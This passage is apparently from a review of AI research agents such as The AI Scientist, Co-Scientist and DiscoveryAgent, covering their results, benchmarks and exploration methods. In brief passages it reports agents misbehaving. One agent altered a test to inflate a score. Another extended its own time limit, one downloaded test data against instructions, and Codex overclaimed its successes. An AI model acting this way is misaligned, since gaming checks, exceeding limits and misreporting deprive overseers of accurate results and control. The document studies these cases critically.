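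But the reviewer was much more lenient than the human committees. It accepted 52 per cent of the papers that ICLR had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for the committees, and rejected only 17 per cent of those that ICLR had accepted, compared with 52 per cent. This leniency makes it a poor filter for a system that can produce papers cheaply. The reviewer's scores are also the main evidence that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer base models and more computing power.

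### One paper at a workshop

To test three papers with human reviewers, the team submitted them, with the organisers' consent, to an ICLR 2025 workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers the workshop reviewed were AI-generated, but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45 per cent. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two were not good enough to be accepted. The team withdrew all three, as planned from the start, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had agreed on standards for such work.

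The system wrote the papers without human edits, but people kept the most promising outputs at each step and chose the final three for working code, correct formatting and fit with the workshop. Lu and colleagues rightly point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, among many others. The one-in-three success rate therefore applies only to papers people had already picked, and the rate for everything the system produced could be much lower. The workshop also accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference, so three typical submissions would have produced about two acceptances.

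The successful paper tested whether penalising abrupt changes in a network's internal representations would help it combine familiar elements in new ways. The penalty didn't help, but the workshop was about ideas that fail, so a negative result was suitable. Yamada and colleagues found further problems with the paper, including possible overlap between datasets, inaccurate captions and a failure to explain clearly which part of the network was penalised. They judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

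Sakana AI announced that the paper had passed "a rigorous human peer-review process". The Nature article is more careful and notes that workshops have lower standards for acceptance. Passing peer review also doesn't establish that a finding is correct, since workshop reviewers don't usually rerun the experiments.

### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana's 2026 successor, The Agentic Scientist, gives each step to a general coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. These agents can work through a large collection of files, run programs, read the errors and continue without detailed instructions. They replace Aider's short edits and the second version's tree of separate scripts. The scaffold now only defines the task, coordinates the agents and checks their work.

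People supply a starting program and a scoring program, or have an agent draft them, and several workers then search in parallel. Each worker alternates between two agents. The first, which can read earlier results but can't run experiments, writes down a hypothesis, a plan and criteria that the experiment must meet. The second carries out the plan. Writing the hypothesis down first makes it harder to invent one afterwards to fit the results. Once the search ends, the system runs ablations on the best program and writes a paper with a record linking each claim to its source. Lange and colleagues cite audits in which a language model found flaws far more reliably from logs and code than from the paper alone.

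They built the system to work with people because they think fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius" and tend towards short-sighted hill-climbing, which means keeping a change only if it improves the score. A minimal example is autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes it as an agent that repeatedly edits one file, trains a model for a fixed time, and keeps or discards the edit. Small adjustments to known methods often bring quick gains, so the agent may end up doing little more than tuning settings. An unfamiliar idea may need several changes before it works at all, and a strict hill-climber abandons it after the first.

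The Agentic Scientist also uses hill climbing, since a worker replaces its best program only when a new one scores higher. In one case it improved the training of a mathematics model, raising the model's test accuracy from 47.8 to as much as 68.0 per cent. It did this mostly by combining published techniques, which it could have found online or learned in its own training.

The agent produced a more interesting result when it worked on Doc-to-LoRA, a method that turns each section of a long document into a set of small adjustments to a language model. When the method combined the adjustments from every section, the model mixed up the facts. The agent tried redesigning the network and changing its training, but neither helped much. It then changed the method to use the question to choose which section's adjustments to apply. This raised accuracy from at most 51.7 per cent to 90.8 per cent,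 and two smaller changes raised it to 98.0 per cent. The test was artificial, since the model only had to find a number hidden in a long text, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that none of their evaluations measures novelty.

They also varied parts of the system, mainly on the mathematics task. Two workers matched the best result of a single worker in less than half the time, but adding more workers didn't help. Sharing conclusions between workers sped up the search, but the difference in final scores was not statistically significant. In 70 runs on five other tasks, the choice of base model affected the automated review scores more than the choice of coding agent did.

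Lange and colleagues conclude from these results that reliable autonomy depends on the coordination between agents as well as on the base model. The support for this is thin because none of these comparisons removes the coordinating layer entirely, and the tests on the mathematics task used only three runs per setting.

In two of three runs in the same experiments, a coding agent called Pi raised the mathematics model's score without improving its training. It changed the test to take a majority vote over several answers to each problem instead of scoring a single answer. The instructions called for better training but didn't require the test to stay the same. Neither the scoring program nor the list of criteria caught the change, and the researchers found it only when they checked the runs by hand. The first AI Scientist had done something similar when it edited its code to extend its own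 time limit.

The team also used a development version to help write a paper on training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual method. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted it as a talk after one strong accept, one weak accept and one weak reject. People had chosen the topic, set the rules for a valid method and prepared some of the experiments. They also corrected the draft before submission. For example, where it claimed that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one, they wrote that the two were on par. They removed citations that didn't support the text and added a missing citation to the original work on the method. The acceptance is therefore evidence that the system is useful as an assistant.

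### Pipeline or single agent?

*EurekAgent* (2026) argues that a fixed research pipeline may become unnecessary as coding agents improve. It recommends giving general agents a well-designed environment instead of prescribing each step.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *ResearchFlow-Eval*. Each system had to carry out a project based on a published study, which decoded movements from recordings of brain activity. The systems didn't see the study itself. They received a description of the problem, the data, one graphics processor and up to 72 hours, and had to establish ten claims with explicit criteria for success. Five of the systems used the same base model, GPT-5.5:

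| System | Design | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | General coding agent | 45.0 |
| ARIS | Codex with added research skills | 43.0 |
| Orchestra | Codex with added research skills | 39.2 |
| DeepScientist | Research pipeline | 37.3 |
| AutoResearchClaw | Research pipeline | 21.4 |

AutoResearchClaw failed at the same stage in both its runs, once because of a missing software import and once because it misidentified the dataset. A general coding agent can usually fix a missing import and continue. DeepScientist planned about as well as Codex, but its results scored zero for quality in every evaluation.

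These scores are averages over only two runs, with language models as judges, and the systems also differed in their instructions and software. The AI Scientist was not among them. *SciDER* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Its research pipeline scored 0.780 on a set of machine-learning tasks, compared with 0.550 for a rival framework, AIRA. But SciDER used Claude Sonnet 4 and AIRA used GPT-5, so the pipeline's design may not explain the gap.

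In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, newer base models raised the score, but adding research skills and pipelines did not. Codex scored 45.0 with GPT-5.5, 63.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.6 with GPT-6 Astra. Even with GPT-6 Astra, Codex did not reliably assess its own progress. In its first run, it reported success on eight of the ten claims, but the evaluators' judge confirmed four.

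## Where do an agent's hypotheses come from?

A discovery agent can reach a hypothesis by generalising from data, inferring a cause that would explain an observation, or combining findings from separate literatures. BACON generalised when it found the same value of $D^3s^2$ for six planets and proposed that the value is constant. DENDRAL inferred a cause when it proposed a molecule that would have produced the measured spectrum.

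Philosophers call this second kind of inference abduction. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catalytic reaction that slows down over time. If molecules were gradually blocking the places on the catalyst where the reaction happens, chemists would expect a slowdown, so the slowdown is a reason to suspect blocking. It doesn't prove blocking, because heat damage to the catalyst could have the same effect. To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to find a prediction that follows from only one of them, for example that cleaning the catalyst will restore the reaction's speed.

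The classic case of joining literatures dates from 1986, when the information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of medical papers that hardly cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, tend to have more viscous blood. Swanson therefore proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's.

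Language models have been trained on far more papers than any person could read, so this third route should suit them. But they can also recall a published hypothesis, which may look the same as a new one.

### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's Co-Scientist works mainly from the literature. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a group of agents all built on Gemini 2.0. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language and can add papers, constraints or ideas.

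A Generation agent searches the web, summarises what it finds and uses the summary to form hypotheses. It also simulates debates between experts, in which the base model generates every side of the argument over several turns and ends with a refined hypothesis. Finally, it looks for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true, and combines them into a complete hypothesis.

A Reflection agent then reviews each hypothesis, first quickly and then with a literature search. It also splits each hypothesis into its assumptions and checks them one by one. When the team tested it on ideas that were already published, the agent rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 on average without the literature search and 2.38 with it.

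The hypotheses that survive enter a tournament, where a Ranking agent compares them in pairs and picks a winner each time. Leading hypotheses get a debate over several turns, and weaker ones a single comparison. The results feed into Elo ratings, which chess players use. If hypotheses A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A and its new rating are:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}} \qquad R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

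$S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating. New hypotheses in Co-Scientist start at 1,200. Suppose a new hypothesis is matched against a leading one rated 1,400, and $K$ is 32, a common value in chess. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the leader drops to 1,376. If it loses, the more likely result, it drops about 8 points to 1,192.

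An Evolution agent combines several winning hypotheses, simplifies them, fills gaps in their reasoning or deliberately moves away from them. It adds each new version to the tournament as a separate hypothesis, so a bad revision can't overwrite a good original. A Meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts, without changing the base model.

Across 203 research goals, the Elo ratings of the best hypotheses rose the longer the system ran. But these ratings only measure how often a language model preferred one hypothesis to others, and there is some evidence that the base model judged correctness poorly. Even with the Meta-review agent's help, Co-Scientist's reviews scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one with a probability of only 0.597 on a dataset the team had built and 0.634 on a set of difficult science questions, where guessing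 would give 0.5.

Human experts slightly preferred Co-Scientist's output to that of three single models. The experts had written 11 goals, and they ranked the four systems on these from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a system ranked at random would average 2.5.

### Drugs for leukaemia and liver scarring

The laboratory tests are better evidence than the ratings. In the first, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five drugs from 30 of its top-ranked suggestions, and three made leukaemia cells less viable. One of these, binimetinib, worked at very low doses in most of the cell lines. However, doctors had already tried it in patients with advanced leukaemia, with limited success. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but experiments on cell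 lines can't test that idea.

The team then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and two of them, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect. The third, KIRA6, had very different effects on different cells:

| Cell line | Concentration of KIRA6 that halves growth (nM) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
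| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity between KG-1a and the control cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control, so a dose high enough to halve their growth would have slowed the control cells' growth even more. The idea was also only partly new. According to Co-Scientist's own output, other researchers had already explored the protein that KIRA6 blocks as a target in this leukaemia, though not with this compound.

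Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects, while in KG-1a cells they did so in some combinations and weakened each other's effects in others. All of these results are hard to interpret unless we know how often the same oncologists would have succeeded without the system. Results from cell lines also can't establish that a treatment is safe or effective in people (Thakur, 2026, *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*).

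The test on liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue, did include a comparison with a scientist. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two drugs from his own reading and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's reduced fibrosis, including vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. The result is encouraging, but the comparison is tiny. If exactly two of the five drugs worked, splitting the five at random would put both in Co-Scientist's group three times in ten.

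Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes drug-retargeting hypotheses as "largely straightforward", because each is a claim that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. Co-Scientist's best-known hypothesis is more interesting because it proposes a mechanism.

### The borrowed tails

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Many have a shell containing DNA, called a capsid, and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA that can travel between cells in phage-like particles, sometimes taking genes for antibiotic resistance with them. One family of these, the cf-PICIs, makes its own capsids but not its own tails. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found identical cf-PICIs in different species of bacteria, which was puzzling because a phage usually infects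 only a narrow range of bacteria.

Their experiments, not yet published, had shown that cells release cf-PICI capsids without tails, and that the capsids then pick up tails from the phages of various species. Different tails let them enter different hosts. The team asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could spread between species, and two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses. The first was that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages to expand their range of hosts. According to Google DeepMind, Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to check whether his computer had been compromised, but it had not been.

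People disagree about how much previous publications had revealed. A BBC report, quoted on Slashdot, stated that the hypothesis had not appeared anywhere else. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) adds that the team had held back its results because of a pending patent, and concludes that Co-Scientist could not have known about them.

But Co-Scientist's input included a closely related paper from the same laboratory. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023) had shown that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and need only tails from phages. It had also reported signs of similar elements in other bacteria, including *Salmonella* and *Klebsiella*. Given that paper and a question about how the elements reach new species, it is fairly natural to guess that they use tails from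 different phages.

"Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés says of the idea in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a New Scientist article that Kowatek reposted. He says the team also tried other AI systems and none found the answer, even though some had the paper describing it.

The hypothesis therefore looks like a good example of joining published findings. It was correct and unpublished, and the people who knew the subject best had missed it for some time. In 2023 they thought a cf-PICI could use tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded partly because it overlooked this apparent restriction, in which case its success would be as much luck as insight. The summary of its hypothesis in the Nature paper also doesn't mention capsids attaching to tails outside the cell, the step the laboratory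 had missed.

Google DeepMind suggests that having the hypothesis earlier would have saved the team years. It might have saved some, but the team would still have had to do the experiments. Co-Scientist's first suggestion in 2024 was also only one of five. Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, assessed all five and report that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

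### Why agents propose similar things

Bisht and colleagues give three reasons to think that, if many laboratories ask language models what to test, the models will mostly give them the same answers.

People tend to give AI systems problems with plenty of data and a number to improve. In research on solid battery electrolytes, for example, it is easier to optimise a material's ionic conductivity than its manufacturing cost or its stability against the electrodes. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant.

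They support this argument with figures from Hao and colleagues (2026), who analysed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with scientists collectively studying a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics and engaging 22 per cent less with one another's work. These figures describe scientists using AI tools, not agents choosing their own hypotheses, so they fit the argument about problem selection better than any claim about what language models propose. Scientists who adopt AI may also differ from others in many ways.

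The second reason is that published papers leave out most failures. A model trained on papers therefore lacks information that a chemist may have, such as the fact that three groups have quietly given up on a material. Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations. When Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) did train a model on unpublished failed syntheses, the model predicted better conditions for making a family of crystals than experienced chemists did.

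The third reason is preference training, in which developers adjust a language model towards answers that people rate highly. Raters tend to prefer familiar answers, and Bisht and colleagues cite measurements by Kirk and colleagues (2023) in which such training reduced the variety of a model's output. They also cite a finding that leading models score below the average of the top half of people on a test of unusual word associations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model could score below that level and still beat the average person.

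To see how similar the hypotheses are in practice, they tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI on 50 materials papers and 52 biology papers. In one task, the models read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them, so similar answers were desirable. In the other, the models read the full paper and proposed new hypotheses that would extend it. Each model gave ten answers per paper for each task.

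The researchers converted each answer into a vector (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and measured how closely the vectors matched, with 1 meaning they point in the same direction. For the new hypotheses, they also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten contained, from 1 if all ten were copies of one idea to 10 if all were unrelated.

| New hypotheses | Materials | Biology |
|---|---|---|
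| Similarity within one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity between providers | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in one answer from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Asking ten models instead of one therefore added less than one distinct idea. The answers varied somewhat more than in the task with a fixed answer, but by less than the researchers had expected. Open-weight models were just as similar as the others.

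The experiment is good evidence that consulting several models is a poor way to get variety. It doesn't show that preference training is the cause, and Bisht and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with this. Comparing the same models before and after preference training would test it more directly. It is also unclear how varied human suggestions would be. All the answers for a given paper were about extending that paper, so they were bound to share a subject and much of their vocabulary, and ten biologists given the same task might overlap a good deal too.

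Bisht and colleagues anticipate the objection that human scientists are also biased and follow fashions. They answer that scientists correct each other's biases through replication and criticism, but that a second AI system with the same biases as the first would correct little. This seems right if people use one model to check another's ideas, but shared biases seem to matter less if people test the ideas in a laboratory.

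The phage question is a small piece of counter-evidence, since Co-Scientist found an answer that other AI systems missed. This suggests that a scaffold, or just more computing time, can sometimes take a system beyond the obvious suggestions. Bisht and colleagues also accept that language models can connect distant fields, but they are more doubtful that models can come up with ideas that contradict the literature, such as Dan Shechtman's 1982 observation of a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out. Google DeepMind describes a related trade-off, in which agents tuned for caution tend towards safe, familiar ideas, while agents tuned for originality make more mistakes.

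### Explaining data instead of papers

An agent with data to explain may find a hypothesis in the data that no paper suggests. Xie and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with MechHypoBench, a set of 300 tasks in which agents had to infer a mechanism from observations.

Each task was based on a mechanism from a published paper, expressed as equations. The variables in a real dataset from another source served as the conditions, so the data had the uneven sampling of real research, but the equations determined the outcomes. Telltale scientific terms were replaced to stop agents from recalling the original paper. The agent analysed part of the data and wrote its hypothesis in words.

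A separate language model read only the hypothesis and predicted whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed. The agent hadn't seen any of these comparisons. The score was the percentage of correct predictions. As controls, the researchers also scored an empty hypothesis and a "shuffled" one that didn't match the task.

| Source of the hypothesis | Easy tasks (%) | Hard tasks (%) |
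|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6 | 82.9 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 (idea step only) | 59.2 | 43.8 |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.2 | 34.0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7 | 28.8 |
| Shuffled control | 38.1 | 39.9 |
| AutoDiscovery (40 tasks) | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| Empty control | 16.7 | 16.8 |

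The specialised AI scientists did worse than a general coding agent with the same base model. AutoDiscovery, which searches for results that would change its beliefs, was tested on only 40 of the tasks because it needed about 112 model calls for each. On those 40, Codex scored 47.1 per cent on the easy tasks and 35.8 per cent on the hard ones. Giving the coding agents a library of scientific instructions didn't consistently help.

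On the hard tasks, most of the general agents scored below the shuffled control. This is partly because an agent that failed to produce a valid answer got the empty control's result, which happened in 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks, depending on the setup. The choice of tasks probably matters too, because Xie and colleagues classed a task as hard if looking at each variable separately gave the wrong answer in at least six of ten comparisons. On such tasks, an agent that reports the obvious pattern will be wrong more often than a hypothesis about something else. The agents did beat the shuffled control on a second measure, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

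Xie and colleagues also gave two of the agents summaries of how the outcome varied across conditions. The summaries contained no new data, but they raised scores by 10 percentage points. Asking the agents to keep structured notes of their own findings added only about 2. Part of the difficulty is therefore noticing the relevant patterns in the first place. Even with the summaries, the agents' scores stayed well below the score for the true mechanism stated in words.

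### Letting scientists choose

Early comparisons of human and machine ideas led some researchers to keep people in charge of this step. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues asked specialists in language processing to judge research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. In a 2025 follow-up, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds. According to the summary in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), the machine ideas seemed more novel at first but were less feasible, and they lost novelty once carried out. The models in those studies are now old, but the lesson that ideas can look better on paper than in practice still applies to Co-Scientist's tournament.

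DiscoveryAgent, which Queen and colleagues released in November 2026, works in rounds, with agents investigating one hypothesis by themselves in each. Between rounds, the system proposes several candidates for the next hypothesis, and a scientist can choose, edit or replace them. The scientist can also question an audit agent, which can access the full record of the work so far.

One study compared steered and autonomous versions of an agent on predicting how mutations affect proteins. A machine-learning scientist with experience of proteins guided the steered version towards learning the effects of mutations directly from measurements. The autonomous version mostly combined the scores of existing predictors. Across 217 sets of measurements, the steered version's predictions had a median rank correlation of 0.551 with the measured effects, compared with 0.531 for the autonomous version. The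 steered version did better on 134 of the 217 sets.

The difference is statistically significant, but the test treats the sets of measurements as the sample. This shows that one finished model was better than another, not that steering generally helps. A different scientist might have steered the system to a worse model. The autonomous version did about as well as a general coding agent running in a loop, which scored 0.530.

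The scientists' contributions are clearer in the case studies. An astronomer worked with DiscoveryAgent for 16 rounds on estimating the distances of galaxies, and often had to restate the goal because picking out nearby galaxies and measuring distances precisely required different models. An economist used it to study the cost of home insurance in Florida. The agent kept trying to draw causal conclusions from survey data that could only support descriptive ones, and the economist had to correct it between rounds. They ended with the descriptive finding that in 2023 the poorest quarter of insured homeowners spent 6.6 per cent of their income on insurance, while the richest quarter spent 1.2 per cent.

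To choose its next hypothesis well, an agent also needs to know whether its last result was sound. Queen and colleagues inserted errors into a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's runs and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. The four with an audit agent found 3.5 errors on average, compared with 0.25 for the four with only the paper and code. An audit agent also found that the autonomous protein run had downloaded test data against instructions, so the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the later rounds.

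In a third study, on genes and autoimmune disease, the agent supplied more of the idea. A computational biologist steered the work, and several early hypotheses failed. In the fifth round, DiscoveryAgent proposed looking at "relay genes", which many genes regulate and which influence many others. These were more common among genes linked to autoimmune disease. Because the system records each step, others can check which suggestions came from the agent and which from the biologist, which is rarely clear from a finished paper.

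## How does an agent choose what to investigate next?

An agent with several hypotheses and a limited budget has to decide what to test first. It can exploit what it already knows by staying close to whatever has worked best, or explore by trying something less certain. Exploring usually takes longer than exploiting to produce good results, and it does so only if the agent learns something that improves its later choices.

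Suppose a laboratory has two methods of growing a crystal. Method A has worked in 6 of 10 attempts and method B in 1 of 2. A has the better record, but two attempts are very little evidence about B. An agent that always picks the method with the better record may use A forever, even if B would work nine times in ten.

A common remedy is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, which gives a larger bonus to options the agent has tried less often. If $N$ is the total number of attempts and $n$ is the number of attempts at a given option, that option's score is usually its average result plus $\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$. Here A scores 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 and B scores 0.50 + 1.58 = 2.08, so the agent tries B next. If B keeps failing, its average and its bonus both shrink, and the agent goes back to A.

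As *You can't skip exploration* argues, even the best reasoner would have to run experiments to learn details it doesn't know. Good reasoning helps it choose better experiments.

### How much an experiment should teach

If the aim is to find out which hypothesis is true, an agent can score each experiment by its expected information gain. This is the entropy of the agent's current beliefs minus the entropy it expects to be left with after the result:

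$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[p(h)] - \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, H[p(h \mid y, x)] \qquad H[p] = -\sum_h p(h)\log_2 p(h)$$

Here $x$ is the experiment, $y$ a possible result and $h$ a hypothesis. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one hypothesis is certain.

An agent might have two equally likely hypotheses and a test that comes out positive with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The first hypothesis then has a probability of 0.9 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one. Either result reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the test provides 0.53 bits of information. A weaker test, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, provides only 0.03 bits.

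| | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result under each hypothesis | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Uncertainty left after the result (bits) | 0.469 | 0.971 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.531 | 0.029 |
| Price | 20 | 1 |
| Gain per unit of price | 0.027 | 0.029 |

If the strong test costs twenty times as much as the weak one, the weak test gives slightly more information for the money, and an agent that divides gain by price will choose it. But this rule only accounts for the next test. Each repeat of the weak test adds less information on average than the one before, so twenty independent repeats gain about 0.42 bits in total, less than the 0.58 bits expected from multiplying the first test's gain by twenty. If the agent then picks the more likely hypothesis, it will be wrong about 19 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent after one strong test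 at the same total price. The predecessor of the robot scientist Adam dealt with this problem by estimating the total cost of reaching an answer, rather than only the value of the next experiment.

Expected information gain accounts only for the hypotheses on the agent's list. If the true explanation is missing, an experiment can score highly even though it only helps the agent choose between two wrong ones. The agent also needs to know how likely each result is under each hypothesis. Adam's metabolic model supplied such predictions, but a language-model agent often has to guess.

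### Finding the best recipe

Many researchers want a better material or a higher yield and don't yet need to know why it works. A self-driving laboratory combines robots that make and measure samples with a program that picks the next recipe. The program often uses Bayesian optimisation, which suits experiments that are slow or expensive.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untested recipe $x$, the model gives a predicted result $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, which tends to be larger for recipes unlike those already tested. An acquisition function combines the two into a score. The robots make the recipe with the highest score, and the program adds the result to its data and fits the model again. One simple acquisition function is another upper confidence bound:

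$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

The number $\kappa$ sets how much weight the program gives to uncertainty. Suppose recipe A has a predicted yield of 80 per cent with an uncertainty of 1 point, and recipe B has 74 per cent with an uncertainty of 5. With $\kappa = 2$, B scores 84 and A scores 82, so the program tries B next. With $\kappa = 1$, A scores 81 and B scores 79, so it tries A. Another popular function, expected improvement, estimates how much a recipe will improve on the best result so far. If that result is 79 per cent, A's expected improvement is 1.1 points and B's is 0.4, so the program tries A. Somebody chose the function and the value of $\kappa$, so the laboratory is not making these decisions entirely on its own.

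Finding the best recipe is different from finding out why it works. Suppose a reaction gives its highest yield at 80°C, and either the catalyst or the product might break down at higher temperatures. Both explanations predict the same best temperature, so an optimiser has no reason to distinguish them. A chemist could do so by heating some finished product to 100°C without the catalyst. An optimiser would never choose this experiment because its yield is zero, but its expected information gain could be high.

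The two aims can also help each other. CAMEO, the materials platform from 2020, mapped how crystal structure varied with composition and used the map to search for a better material. But no one can tell from a fitted curve alone whether the same recipe will work with a different catalyst.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Information gain needs a list of hypotheses, and Bayesian optimisation needs a quantity to improve. Research on artificial curiosity looks for a reward that an agent can use without either. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, trace several versions of the idea. (One of them is Jürgen Schmidhuber, who developed many of these methods.)

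An early method rewarded an agent whenever its predictions were wrong, which encouraged it to go where it still had something to learn. But some things can never be predicted. In the "noisy TV" problem, a robot rewarded for prediction errors can spend all its time in front of a television showing random static, because it never learns to predict the next picture.

A later version rewards learning progress, meaning how fast the agent's prediction errors shrink. For example, an agent might watch one machine that tosses a fair coin and another that follows a complicated rule. At first it predicts both wrongly half the time. After a hundred rounds it still gets half the coin tosses wrong, but only a tenth of the other machine's outputs. An agent rewarded for prediction error would now choose the coin, while one rewarded for learning progress would choose the other machine. Rewarding expected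 information gain also steers the agent away from the coin, because another toss teaches it almost nothing once it is sure the coin is fair.

Learning progress is harder to measure than prediction error because the agent has to compare two noisy estimates. Amayuelas and colleagues note that, for this reason, prediction error worked better as a reward in WorldLLM, a system that revises written hypotheses about a simulated world. A method that in theory can leave an agent stuck on random distractions may still do well in a world with few of them.

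Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search rewards an agent for behaving differently from before, whether or not it gets closer to a goal. This can help in a maze where the direct route to the exit is a dead end. Programs that evolve computer code often keep a varied set of candidates for a similar reason. But random static is also always new, so the results depend on how the designers measure difference. Hypotheses have the same problem, since anyone can produce endless new ones by adding conditions such as "among left-handed people born in March".

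### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applies some of these ideas to language-model agents. The user supplies a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. The agent proposes an experiment (here, an analysis of the existing data) and a hypothesis that predicts the outcome. It then writes and runs the code, with up to six attempts to get it working. Other calls to the base model check the result.

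The agent looks for Bayesian surprise, which is how far a result moves its beliefs. AutoDiscovery measures surprise after each experiment and uses it to decide where to look next. If an agent's probabilities are consistent, the average surprise it should expect from an experiment equals its expected information gain.

To measure belief, the system asks the base model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, 30 separate times whether the hypothesis is true. It then asks 30 more times with the experimental result in the prompt. If $n$ is 30, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of "true" answers before and after, the two beliefs are:

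$$\text{prior} = \text{Beta}(1 + k_1,\; 1 + n - k_1)$$

$$\text{posterior} = \text{Beta}(1 + k_1 + k_2,\; 1 + 2n - k_1 - k_2)$$

A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1, and its mean is the first value divided by the sum of both. The size of the surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the 2025 version, however, a result counted as surprising only if the mean reached or crossed 0.5, so that the model changed its mind about which way to lean. The following cases are invented, but use the published formulas:

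| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Prior mean | Posterior mean | Surprising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 16 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 0.53 | 0.48 | Yes |
| 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.52 | No |

The last two cases look the wrong way round, because a slight shift in opinion counts while the near-total collapse of a unanimous one doesn't. A revision in February 2026 replaced the yes-or-no reward with one that grows with the change in the mean, because the old rule discarded useful information about hypotheses near the boundary. It also replaced the true-or-false question with five options from "definitely false" to "definitely true". With only two options, a model that finds a hypothesis fairly likely may answer "true" nearly every time, which makes it seem more certain than it is.

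The posterior includes the earlier answers because new evidence tends to override the model's prior belief. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with the statement that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. The model's belief started at 0.96. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, about what it would be with no prior belief. Combining the two sets of answers gives 0.74, which is more sensible but is roughly the average of the two numbers. By default, a survey of 80 people counts for the same 30 votes as a survey of 80,000, so the size of the study matters only if it affects the model's answers. The revision lets researchers change the weight of the evidence, but they have to choose it themselves.

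### Searching a tree for surprises

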